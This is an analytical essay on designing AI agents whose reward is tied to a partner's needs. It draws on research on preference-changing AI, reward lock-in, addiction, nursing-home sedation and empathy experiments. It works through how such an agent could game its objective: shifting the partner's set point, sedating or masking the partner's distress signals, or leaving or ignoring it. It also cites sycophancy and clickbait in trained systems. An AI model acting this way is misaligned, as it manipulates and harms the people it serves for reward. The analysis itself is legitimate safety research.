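Addiction is one of the better-studied cases. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) propose that cocaine acts on a regulated variable in the brain, probably one tied to dopamine. Each dose quickly raises the variable towards its set point, which makes the drug rewarding. Each dose also raises the set point a little, which slightly increases the user's need. Abstinence slowly lowers the set point again.

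This would explain a well-known experiment in which rats that could inject themselves with cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable, while rats with six hours a day gradually increased theirs until it was about three times as high. In the model, the 23 hours between short sessions are long enough to undo the small rise in the set point, but the 18 hours between long sessions are not. After the simulated rats had escalated their intake, five weeks of restricted access did not bring the set point all the way back.

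Keramati and colleagues infer the set point from behaviour rather than measuring it directly. They tested two further predictions. In data from 17 rats, the animals that started taking cocaine at lower doses also reached higher peak rates of intake, as they would if their set points were higher. In a new experiment, 21 rats responded to a sudden cut in dose with a short burst of extra injections, which is consistent with keeping a variable close to a target. Both results support the existence of a set point that differs between animals, but the evidence that it moves is mostly the escalation of intake, which the model reproduces.

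A coupled agent faces a difficulty because meeting its partner's need can change that need. If the partner used cocaine, each dose the agent supplied would bring relief now but make the partner needier later. Withholding the drug, which most people would call treatment, would eventually lower the set point.

Behaviour can change without a set point moving. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learned to shiver when it heard a bell that signalled coming cold. The animal's target temperature stayed the same and it had only learned to predict the cold, although its behaviour looked like allostatic regulation. An observer could easily mistake this kind of learning for a change in set point, which is a problem for any rule that forbids an agent to move set points but allows it to change everything else. Yoshida and colleagues also mention a proposal that people's financial goals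 act as set points. Such goals can presumably shift in a single conversation.

### Rewarding a system for changing what someone wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues study the same problem in AI systems that serve people. Designers usually train such systems as if a person's preferences were fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead use a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which each step has a world state, s, and a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything about the person that affects how they evaluate events. The system's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one reward function and bad under another.

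For a partner with a single need, s is its energy and θ is its set point. Hunger and fullness are levels of s. Carroll and colleagues likewise think satiation should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, since a person who refuses a second breakfast still has the same standards.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further exposure is worth +100. Doing nothing is worth 10 per step to the original Bob. If the system adds up each step's reward according to what Bob thinks at that step, the totals are:

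| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to convert Bob. The original Bob would have rated the same three steps at −300.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two standards and a one-way change between them. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always make the change. The worked model has the same structure, so a sufficiently patient agent in it will make any one-off effort needed to move the set point.

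Plain coupling is in one way more permissive than the system in Bob's example. Carroll and colleagues judge each step by the standard the person had when the step began, which is why Bob's first exposure counts as −100. The coupling formula instead calculates the new drive from the new set point, so it measures an alteration against the standard that the alteration has just created. If the worked model used the set point from the beginning of each step, the deviation term would stay at 18 for one step after the alteration, and the score for moving the set point would fall from 17.9 to 16.1, just below the score for helping. But helping would score higher only if the agent were impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.92. At 0.99, the value Yoshida and Man used, moving the set point scores 17.8 and again beats helping.

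There is some evidence that trained systems influence people in the ways these incentives encourage. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count a user's clicks as they happen, so each step is scored by the user's standard at that moment. Language models trained on human ratings learn from judgements people make after reading a response, so training rewards anything that raises the rating, including flattery and hiding information. Carroll and colleagues cite documented cases of clickbait in recommender systems and of sycophancy in language models, which tell users what they want to hear. These cases show that systems can learn to win approval without serving the person better. They are weaker evidence that systems change what people want, because someone can enjoy flattery or click on a bad headline and keep the same standards.

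### Eight choices of set point

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could use when preferences change. For a coupled agent, each objective amounts to a rule about which of the partner's set points should count. The last column gives the best option in the worked model, where only the agent moves the partner's set point.

| Objective | Which set point counts | Best option |
|---|---|---|
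| Real-time reward | The partner's set point at each step | Moving the set point, if the agent is patient |
| Final reward | The set point the partner ends up with | Moving the set point |
| Initial reward | The set point the partner started with | Helping |
| Natural shifts reward | The set points the partner would have had without the agent | Helping |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current set point, but the agent may not affect how set points develop | Helping |
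| Myopic reward | The current set point, with only the next step counting | Helping |
| Privileged reward | A set point that the designer considers correct | Helping, if the designer picks 10 |
| ParetoUD | Every set point the partner could come to have | Doing nothing |

Final reward is the most dangerous of these, although it sounds sensible because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. It lets an alteration change how earlier steps are judged. An agent could leave its partner at an energy of 4 for 99 steps of a 100-step episode, then lower the set point to 4 at the end, and by the final standard the partner would never have been hungry.

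In the worked model, moving the set point scores −1 if the reward is myopic and each step is judged by the set point at its start, because the reward excludes the later benefit. But a myopic agent would also lose most of its ability to help. In Yoshida and Man's grid, an agent that optimizes only the next step has no reason to start walking to the food. A short horizon also doesn't prevent every kind of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system is the most likely to promote it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

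Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use the agent's absence as the baseline, which is a weakness if the partner's body adapts to scarcity. Suppose a partner left unfed at an energy of 4 would gradually come to have a set point of 4. Natural shifts reward would then be calculated from the set point that starvation would have produced, and the agent would have less and less reason to feed the partner. The constrained version might forbid feeding altogether, because food would prevent the adaptation and so count as influence on the set point.

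Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability), along with constrained real-time reward. Under ParetoUD, a policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. The designer then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on by one standard without being worse by another. This protects Bob, but in the worked model it also prevents the agent from helping, merely because the agent could tamper with the partner's set point. The agent could move it to 4, and by that standard any food at all is overfeeding. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is often this restrictive. Inaction is the only policy it allows in Bob's case too.

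### Anchoring the set point

The simplest of these rules to implement is to score the partner against an anchored set point, a fixed value that the agent cannot influence. This corresponds to initial reward if the designer uses the partner's starting set point, and to privileged reward if the designer picks another value.

With the anchor at 10, the agent can still lower the partner's actual set point to 4, but the deviation term stays at 18 because the formula still compares the partner's energy with 10. The change now affects the score only through the effort it takes, so lowering the set point scores −0.1 instead of 17.9. Helping still scores 16.5. Anchoring solves the problem for a partner whose needs never change and whose set point affects nothing else.

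Set points usually do affect something else, though, because they influence what the partner does. Carroll and colleagues give an example that fits homeostasis closely. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system that scores him by his original target can get him to drink two units by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The result is perfect by his original standard but worth −5 by his new one, because he still misses his target and now worries about it too.

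A coupled agent could do the same with food. Suppose a partner can feed itself but always stops one unit short of its set point, so it stays at 9 when the set point is 10. With the anchor at 10, this shortfall adds 0.5 to the agent's drive. If the agent makes a one-off effort of 1 to raise the partner's actual set point to 11, the partner eats until it reaches 10 and the deviation term disappears. The agent gains 0.4, but the partner is still one unit short of its actual set point. Anchoring removed the agent's reason to lower the partner's set point, but in this case it created a reason to raise it.

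The larger problem is that needs change for ordinary reasons. Animals age, finish growing or move somewhere warmer. Suppose the partner in the worked model now needs an energy of 6 instead of 10, and the agent didn't cause the change but is holding the partner's energy at 9.

| What the agent does | Agent's drive with the anchor at 10 | Partner's squared distance from its real set point of 6 |
|---|---|---|
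| Keeps feeding, energy at 9 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Stops feeding, energy at 4 | 18 | 4 |

The agent keeps feeding the partner, although the partner is now further from its real set point than if it were neglected. An agent that followed the current set point would do better here, because its drive would be 5.5 if it continued as before but at most 1 if it cut the ration to hold the partner at 6.

The problem can get worse if the partner can refuse food. A partner that stops eating at 6 adds 8 to the drive of an agent with the anchor at 10, so the agent has a strong incentive to push the partner's appetite back up. Carroll and colleagues call this pattern "reward lock-in". In their example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system keeps him one and converts him again if he recovers.

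Some of the other objectives handle this change well. Natural shifts reward would follow the partner from 10 to 6, since the change would have happened without the agent, but the designer would need a reliable way to estimate this. ParetoUD also gives a sensible answer if 10 and 6 are the only set points the partner could have. Ignoring effort, holding the partner at any level up to 8 is at least as good as neglect when judged by either set point, and ParetoUD would pick a level between 6 and 8. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which set point is right, but the designer has to be able to exclude set points that exist only because the agent could create them.

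### Judging the partner by the agent's own needs

An agent could also ignore the partner's set point and estimate how rewarding the partner's situation would be for itself. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built learning agents that do roughly this. Each agent learns a model of its own reward from its own experience. It then applies that model to what happens to the other agents, without seeing their actual rewards, and uses the estimates in a social preference, such as a preference for others doing well or for less inequality.

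They tested these agents in three games in which selfish learning goes badly. In one, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The best self-referenced agents did better than purely selfish learners in all three games. In Clean Up they produced about as much as agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and usually shared the results more evenly. So an agent doesn't need access to its partners' rewards to learn to cooperate with them, at least when they are all rewarded for the same things.

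Mohamed and colleagues do not discuss tampering with a partner's set points, but their method would remove the direct incentive for it because the calculation does not use the partner's set point. If the agent's own set point is 10, moving the partner's to 4 scores −0.1, the same as with an anchor. The method is also more practical than anchoring because nobody has to specify a value for each partner in advance.

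However, the agent's own needs are a poor guide to those of a partner with a different body. An agent with a set point of 10 would overfeed a partner that needs 6, as in the table above. An agent that needs only 5 could make the opposite error, because it would regard a partner at 4 as almost fine. The partner's shortfall would add just 0.5 to the agent's drive, so if feeding still takes an effort of 1 per step, the agent is better off not feeding it. A partner that needs 10 would then go hungry, even though the agent had no incentive to deceive or manipulate it.

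The closest test of this is a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. The self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards. Among agents that disliked inequality, for example, the worst-off earned 224 when self-referenced and 117 when they saw the true rewards. But no group gave the two agents that valued apples more a different share of them, even when everyone could see the difference in value. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the experiment cannot show whether judging others by oneself misleads an agent that would otherwise have responded to the difference. The test is also mild because every agent still wanted more apples. A partner that has had enough to eat is a harder case because more food harms it.

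A reward model learned from an agent's own life is reliable only for situations similar to those the agent has experienced, so a coupled agent that had never been close to starvation might not recognize it in a partner. If the agent's own set points shifted, its view of everyone else would shift too. An agent whose energy set point moved to 4 would stop noticing hunger in a partner at 4. But it would also want to keep its own energy at 4, so it would share in the harm. That makes cheating by shifting its own set points less attractive than tampering with the partner, provided low energy harms the agent in some way the drive does not capture.

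### Changes that benefit the partner

A rule against all influence on set points would forbid many kind acts. Therapy and teaching often aim to change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues note that such influence can be the main reason for building an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. Anchoring to a person's initial preferences would work against that purpose. In their example, a chatbot learns a user's preferences at the start of therapy and then reinforces the unhealthy thought patterns the user endorsed at that time.

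Good and bad influence can have identical mathematics. Carroll and colleagues show this by reusing Bob's numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. The first nudge is worth −100 to her. Once she is energized, each further nudge is worth +100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no general rule based only on the states, actions and rewards can support both choices.

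The same is true of the worked model. A partner with a set point of 10 and a level of 4 could be a starving animal, in which case moving the set point to 4 is cruel. It could also be a recovering addict whose drug level has fallen but whose craving has not. In that case, lowering the craving to match is the purpose of treatment, and raising the level back to 10 would be a relapse. An agent that sees only the two numbers cannot tell these partners apart.

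Philosophers have a related debate about people who come to want less because they have little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls desires that have shrunk to fit what is available adaptive preferences. He objects mainly to how the change happens. The fox did not choose to stop wanting the grapes, and he learned nothing new about them. Frustration changed his desire without his noticing, so we can infer little from his contentment about whether he is better off without them. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own desires and from changing one's mind through experience.

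One way to test the distinction is to make the option available again. A fox given a ladder would probably want the grapes again, whereas someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will not change their mind because a city flat becomes available. For a coupled agent's partner, the test would be to offer plenty of food and see whether the set point returns to 10. If it does, the lower set point was only an adjustment to scarcity. But the test can miss changes caused by someone else. An agent that permanently lowered the set point would pass, because the partner would keep refusing food that its body needs, even when food was plentiful.

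So the test has to include the partner's own part in the change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express what a person thinks about coming to want different things, and they suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes explicitly. A designer could then keep the set point anchored by default and move the anchor only when the partner approves of the change beforehand. An addict who asks for treatment would qualify, but the original Bob would not, and neither would Diana, who doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired. Some people will think this is right for Diana too, because a trainer that overrides her is paternalistic.

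An agent can also influence approval. If the anchor moves whenever the partner asks, an agent that can persuade a hungry partner to ask for a set point of 4 recovers most of the 17.9 points that anchoring took away, minus the effort of persuasion. Updating the anchor regularly has a similar weakness. Carroll and colleagues observe of retraining that once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one. Path-specific objectives are meant to address this by excluding from the agent's reward any benefit it gets through a change in the partner's wants. Otherwise, someone the agent cannot persuade must decide whether to move the anchor, and that person must know enough about the partner's body to tell a starving animal from a recovering addict.

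## Sedation: acting on the partner's internal state or its signals

The deviation term measures the distance between a partner's registered state and its set point. Anchoring fixes the set point, but an agent can still reduce the distance by making a starving partner register as well fed. In the worked model, this kind of sedation scored 17.75 and feeding scored 16.5, and anchoring the set point at 10 changes neither score.

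### The need, the variable and the signal

A starving partner needs food. A variable inside its body, such as blood sugar, reflects that need, and the partner's face, voice and movements show the variable's state to others. The need, the variable and the signals normally change together, but an agent with the right tools can change the variable or the signals without feeding the partner. The hormone glucagon makes the liver release stored sugar, so an injection can raise blood sugar in a body that has eaten nothing. A drug that relaxes the face hides hunger without changing blood sugar.

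The table puts all three on the worked model's scale, where 10 is the set point and the coupling weight is 0.5.

| What the agent does | Nourishment | Internal variable | Expression reads as | Term computed from the variable | Term computed from the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Feeds the partner | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forces the variable to 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
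| Masks the expression | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 0 |

Forcing the partner's internal variable works however the designer computes the term for the partner's state, whereas masking the partner's signals works only on an agent that judges that state by expression. In the simulations by Yoshida and Man, the body is only an energy number, so an agent that could overwrite that number would in effect be feeding its partner. The distinction between overwriting and feeding matters once the variable is only a sign of something else, as it is in any real body.

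A mask has an advantage over moving the set point if the partner keeps declining. Lowering the set point to match the decline scored at most 17.7 in the worked model. A mask that reads 10 keeps reading 10 however far the partner declines, so it still scores 17.75. A weak sedative is less attractive because, at an effort of 0.25 per step, it beats feeding only if it makes the partner seem less than about 1.6 units short.

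### Reward that follows an estimate

Animals respond to signs of nourishment as well as to nourishment itself. In the model by Keramati and Gutkin, the reward for a mouthful is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

where H is the body's current state and K̂ is the effect that taste and smell lead the animal to expect. The body then changes by K, the actual effect. The thirsty animals that ignored water delivered straight to the stomach could not taste it, so K̂ was zero and pecking for it earned nothing.

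Reward depended on the water's taste, but its actual effect on the body still determined when the animals were sated. When experimenters split the water between mouth and stomach in different proportions, the animals stopped pecking after the same total amount.

Later evidence complicates this separation. According to the 2018 review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, rats in some studies worked for food delivered directly to the stomach, though only for about 30% of their normal calories. In another study, rats pressed a bar for a stomach infusion and a sweet taste together, but not for either alone. So the bodily effect seems to contribute to reward, and a false taste is not always enough.

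Suppose that a coupled agent calculated its partner's relief with Keramati and Gutkin's equation. The partner is at 4, and the agent gives it a sweetener that tastes like five units of food but contains none. The agent's reward is 0.5 × (36 − 1) = 17.5. A real meal of that size would earn the same reward, but it would raise the partner to 9, and a second meal would then be punishing. After the sweetener the partner is still at 4, so the next dose earns 17.5 again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward from repeated doses approaches 175, while curing the partner completely earns at most 18.

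This happens because the rewards no longer cancel from one step to the next. The agent is rewarded for reaching a drive of 1, then starts the next step at a drive of 36 without being penalized for the rise. An agent that learned from the partner's continued hunger would eventually lower its estimate of the sweetener. An agent with a fixed estimate would earn more reward this way than by helping or by ordinary sedation, but only while the partner stayed hungry.

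### Masking an expression

Yoshida and Man's decoder avoids this particular loop because the agent computes the drive from decoded estimates both before and after each step. The agent is therefore rewarded only once for a mask, and loses that reward if the mask comes off.

Even a single false expression would be rewarded. If the Possessor in the grid could make a Partner at −0.5 display an expression that decodes to 0, the 0.125 that the Partner adds to the Possessor's drive would vanish. Yoshida and Man multiply each fall in drive by 100 to get the reward, so the Possessor would receive 12.5. The Partner would go on starving and die after about 167 steps.

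A suitable mask would be easy to find. Both agents produce their expressions with the same fixed network, so a well-fed Possessor could give the Partner a copy of its own expression. Other masks would probably work too, because the decoder turns five numbers into one and many combinations should give the same output, including some that no real body would produce.

More training would not reveal the deception, because the decoder trains only on the Possessor. The decoder's training error could be close to zero while it was completely wrong about the Partner. No agent in the experiments could exploit this design weakness.

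### Sympathy and approval in people

People rarely drug their friends, even though they have something like a deviation term for them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, offers an explanation in *Social drives 1* (2025). He divides human social motivation into several streams of reward. One of these, "Sympathy Reward", makes it pleasant when friends seem happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. It depends on how friends seem, which can differ from how they are actually doing.

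Byrnes argues that sympathy on its own gives people a motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, if a drug existed that worked that well, or to put the friend into an experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. He argues that it also gave people a motive to perform lobotomies. In each case, the person's objections count only as a further sign of unhappiness. He thinks people usually hold back because of "Approval Reward", the wish that friends and people they admire will think well of them. For example, someone who imagines the friend finding out about the antidepressant feels bad about the plan.

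Byrnes has little direct evidence for this. He reasons mostly from everyday experience and from a brain circuit he calls hypothetical. The closest thing to a test is his observation that people feel better than normal after relieving someone's suffering. Sympathy should only remove the bad feeling, so he attributes the extra pleasure to approval. This suggests people who help have some motive besides sympathy, but it doesn't show what stops them from drugging their friends. They might fear the law, or respect a friend's choices even when nobody would think less of them for interfering.

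Lobotomy is also an awkward example for him, because an approval drive protects a patient only if the people whose approval matters would object to the operation. António Egas Moniz, who introduced lobotomy, won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Surgeons who performed it could expect their colleagues' admiration, so approval may have encouraged them.

The coupled agents described so far have no approval drive. A designer could add one, but a partner cannot disapprove of a drug it does not know about, and a heavily sedated partner may not disapprove of anything. The approval would have to come from an informed third party, or from the partner before the agent acted.

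### Quieting residents in nursing homes

Some American nursing homes have sedated residents whose behaviour was a sign of an unmet need. Antipsychotic drugs treat conditions such as schizophrenia, but can also sedate. US regulators have not approved them for dementia, and warn that they may increase the risk of death in elderly people who have it. In *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed 40 inspections of homes that used these drugs.

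At a care home in Virginia, a woman with dementia got upset and made noise at night when staff were slow to answer her call light. The home gave her antipsychotics, citing her yelling at night. At another home, a physician raised a man's dose because he seemed more agitated, but the man turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, even singing, but the home did not reconsider the higher dose.

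Both residents were signalling a need, and the homes acted on the signal rather than the need. They seem to have done so largely because it took less effort. One director of nursing told inspectors that medication always came first because it was "fastest and easiest". Another resident disliked the shower spray and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup, but her home gave her antipsychotics and left the cup out of her care plan.

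These cases are only an analogy for a coupled agent. The staff had too little time, and they may have wanted quiet for its own sake rather than as relief from sympathy. The sample was also not meant to be representative. According to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, the inspections date from 2018 to 2021. In June 2026 the inspector general announced a nationwide analysis of how many residents receive these drugs.

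The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates these homes, reports in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* that the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025. CMS does not expect the figure to reach zero, because some residents need the drugs.

However, the measure excludes residents with schizophrenia and affects a home's public star rating, so homes had an incentive to diagnose schizophrenia. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia*, a companion to the report on dementia, found homes doing this to hide their misuse of the drugs and improve their ratings. An earlier review, *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs*, found that nearly a third of the residents whom homes reported as having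 schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for it. The false diagnoses hid from the regulator the use of drugs that had already quieted residents' signals to staff.

### Better measurements

The simplest remedy for masking is to couple the agent to the partner's true state. A simulation can supply this state directly, and masking the expression then scores −0.25 because the agent spends effort and gains nothing. In a real body, the designer has to couple the agent to something measurable, such as blood sugar, and the agent can manipulate that instead.

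A sensor that the agent cannot touch has the same limitation. It prevents the agent from faking the reading, but an agent with no access to the blood-sugar meter can still inject glucagon. A separate sensor is still clearly better than the partner's expression alone, because the agent might tamper with the expression and the partner might exaggerate its hunger. Byrnes points out that people who care about someone's feelings can likewise be manipulated by anyone who can act well.

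CMS has made a change of this kind. *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced that the agency would add insurance claims to the homes' own reports. The claims show prescriptions that the homes' seven-day reporting window misses and help check schizophrenia diagnoses. The change raised the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. But independent data can also be wrong. WHCA, a trade association for care providers, reported in 2026 that CMS was correcting the new measure because it had counted some residents whose history of schizophrenia should have excluded them.

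Designers could also couple the agent to many variables at once. Starvation affects weight, strength, temperature and much else, and a sedative that fixes one of these leaves the others. It seems obvious that this would favour feeding, but in the worked model it doesn't. Suppose that starvation leaves each of n variables 6 units short, that feeding keeps each of them 1 unit short, and that forcing a variable to its set point takes an effort of 0.25 per step for each one. The agent's remaining drive is then:

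feeding: 1 + 0.5n

forcing every variable: 0.25n

Each added variable makes feeding look worse by comparison, because the small shortfall it leaves counts n times. If feeding kept every variable within half a unit of its set point, its total would be 1 + 0.125n, and feeding would win once there were more than eight variables. So watching many variables helps if the agent is good at helping and has to force each variable separately, but not if it can use a general anaesthetic or mask the whole report at once.

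Nursing homes again provide a rough parallel. While CMS concentrated on antipsychotics, the share of residents prescribed them fell from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019, according to an HHS OIG report quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Voice. Over the same years, the share prescribed anticonvulsants, which also act on the brain, rose from 28% to 40%. HHS OIG also found that the share on some psychotropic drug stayed at about 80%. This looks like substitution, but the inspectors did not assess whether the residents needed the drugs, so some of the increase may have been proper treatment.

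### When sedation is treatment

If no measurement is safe, a designer might forbid the agent to act on the partner's body except by feeding it, but that would rule out much of medicine. An anaesthetist suppresses a patient's signals of distress so that a surgeon can operate. A painkiller for incurable pain doesn't treat the cause, but the patient may only need the pain to stop. In that case, the patient needs the variable itself to change, so forcing it towards its set point counts as help.

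The rules for nursing homes try to allow for this. The American Psychiatric Association accepts antipsychotics for people with dementia only in narrow circumstances, such as when the symptoms are dangerous or greatly distress the patient. Staff should try other approaches first, then use the lowest dose for a short time. An artificial agent could follow most of these rules, for example by offering food before a sedative and keeping the dose small.

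Medicare also forbids sedating residents for the convenience of staff rather than to treat a medical symptom. Sedation for convenience is the most natural description of what went wrong in Virginia, but the rule is hard to apply to a coupled agent because it depends on why the staff gave the drug. Whatever a coupled agent does to its partner, including feeding it, it does to lower its own drive.

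A designer could avoid the question of motive by giving the agent no credit for drug-induced calm. The agent would still anaesthetize a partner before an operation, because the healed body would lower the deviation term later. It would have no reason to sedate a partner instead of feeding it. But it would also have no reason to relieve a dying partner's pain, since the relief ends when the drug wears off and no recovery follows. The agent would need an exception for pain, and someone would have to decide which kinds of distress qualify.

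Consent handles that case better. A dying patient can ask for morphine, and a surgical patient agrees to the anaesthetic beforehand, but nobody in Byrnes's examples consents. Requiring consent also lets the partner judge whether a feeling is a symptom to remove or a useful warning, which an agent may not be able to work out from the variables.

Some partners cannot consent, including many people with advanced dementia. The usual answer is to ask someone who can speak for them. The inspector general has recommended that CMS do more to ensure that residents and their families are fully informed about antipsychotics. An unconscious accident victim may have nobody to speak for them. Doctors treat such patients anyway, assuming they would agree, and most of the patients are glad of it later.

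Later endorsement is a weaker test than consent because the intervention can produce the endorsement. Someone in an experience machine would presumably approve of it, and a lobotomy can leave a patient less able to object to it. The accident victim's gratitude means more because the anaesthetic has worn off by then. A reasonable rule would be to count endorsement only from a partner who is no longer under the influence of the intervention. Permanent sedation could never meet this condition, so it would always need consent in advance.

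A weakness of advance consent is that it depends on the choices available. A starving partner offered only a sedative or nothing will sensibly take the sedative. Its agreement means little unless it knew it could have had food. In the worked model, the agent is 1.25 better off if it doesn't mention the food.

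## Leaving or ignoring the partner

If the deviation term depends on how close the partner is, or on whether the agent sees it or pays attention to it, the agent can end its own discomfort by walking away or looking away, while the partner stays as hungry as before. In the worked model, leaving scored 17.9 when coupling stopped out of range, and feeding scored 16.5.

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent could not reduce the effect of its partner's hunger by moving away, because the hunger counted equally at any distance. Moving away is more likely to work for a physical robot, whose cameras and microphones have a limited range. The easiest rule to write for a partner out of range is to treat no signal as no distress.

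### Coupling that fades

The score of 17.9 assumes that coupling stops as soon as the agent leaves. The coupling weight could also fade gradually:

effective weight = w × 2^(−x)

Here x is the distance to the partner. The same formula applies to inattention if x is instead the number of steps since the agent last observed the partner.

Suppose the agent walks one unit of distance per step, and each step takes an effort of 1. With w at 0.5, the hungry partner adds 18 to the agent's drive at the start, 9 after one step and 4.5 after two. The agent's best walk is seven steps long and scores 15.8, slightly less than feeding, because much of the partner's hunger still adds to the agent's drive as it walks away. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would leave because a few uncomfortable steps hardly matter to it. A ten-step walk then scores 17.7, while feeding still scores 16.5.

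Looking away is even more attractive because it takes no effort. With the same fading weight, it scores 16.4 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 17.8 at 0.99. If the weight drops to zero immediately, looking away scores 18, the highest score possible in the model.

### Who leaves when leaving is easy

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues gave 44 female students a similar choice. Each student watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks that upset her badly, and could then take the remaining shocks in her place. Half of the students could escape easily, because they would have to watch only two of the ten rounds of shocks if they didn't help. The others would have to watch all ten. To vary the students' empathy, the experimenters described Elaine's values and interests as either much like the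 student's own or quite different.

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Each group had eleven students, so one student's decision moves a figure by nine percentage points, but the gap between 18% and 91% is much too large for that to explain. The experimenters used only women to keep gallantry out of the results. Men behaved the same way in later versions of the experiment, according to notes to the book *Altruism* (Atlantic Books, 2017).

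Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, reviewed more than six experiments with this design. They distinguish personal distress (feeling anxious, upset or disturbed) from empathy (feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender). An easy escape reduced helping only among people who felt mostly distress.

They argue that someone who wants their own distress to stop can either help Elaine or leave, and tends to choose whichever is easier. Someone who wants Elaine's suffering to stop can't achieve that by leaving. A coupled agent whose coupling weight fades with distance is like the distressed participants, because its goal is to keep its drive low and feeding the partner is only one way to do that.

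Concern has limits too. When Batson and colleagues told participants in a 1983 experiment that the shocks would be clearly painful, even those who felt mostly empathy helped less if they could easily leave.

### Objections to Batson's reading

Leaving the room doesn't stop a person thinking about Elaine, so participants who felt sorry for her may have expected to go on feeling bad, and helped to avoid it. Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this in *Altruism or Psychological Escape* (2009) by telling participants to expect a memory exercise that would either preserve or erase their memory of a young woman's troubles. Participants with high empathy helped her even when they expected to forget her. This is better evidence than the original design provides, but it depends on participants believing that a psychologist could erase a memory.

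Other critics suggested that people help to avoid shame or guilt. Batson and Shaw describe two studies in which high empathy still led to more helping when participants believed nobody would know if they refused. To test for guilt, experimenters gave some participants an excuse by showing them that only two of the seven people asked before them had agreed to help. The excuse reduced helping among people with low empathy but not those with high empathy.

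The psychologist Robert Cialdini objects to this way of testing one selfish motive at a time. People might help out of guilt in one experiment and to relieve their own sadness in another, so excluding each motive separately doesn't exclude selfishness in general. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues also propose a different explanation, which they call oneness. They suggest that people who take another person's perspective come to see part of themselves in that person, so helping that person is partly helping themselves.

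In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from nothing or an apartment guide up to much larger offers, such as a place to stay. They also rated their empathy and their sense of oneness with the person. Across the three studies, empathy no longer predicted helping once the analysis took oneness into account.

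This is a serious challenge, but the students only imagined helping, whereas Batson's participants expected real shocks. Batson also doubts that empathy comes from seeing oneself in others. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, he describes an experiment in which students read about Kayla, who was injured and was described as a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. On a seven-point scale, they reported less concern for the student (4.25) than for the child (5.42), the dog (5.22) or the puppy (4.84), although the student was the most like them. Similarity isn't quite the same as oneness, so this only partly answers Cialdini.

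A designer can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Coupling already makes the partner's need count as the agent's own, which is close to what Cialdini means by oneness. The designer mainly needs to know whether a motive to help can persist when leaving is easy. In Batson's high-empathy participants it did, whichever explanation is right.

### Rats and unpleasant noises

Researchers studying rats ran into the same problem earlier. In *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat* (1962), Rice and Gainer hung a rat in a harness, where it squealed and wriggled. A second rat could lower it to the floor by pressing a bar, and did so more often than rats shown a hanging block of polystyrene. Rice and Gainer saw this as something like altruism.

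The following year, in *Altruism or Arousal in the Rat?*, Lavery and Foley let rats press a bar to switch off either recorded squeals or white noise. The rats pressed more to stop the white noise. A rat that dislikes loud sounds has a reason to stop a squeal whether or not it cares about the animal making it, and pressing Rice and Gainer's bar relieved both rats at once.

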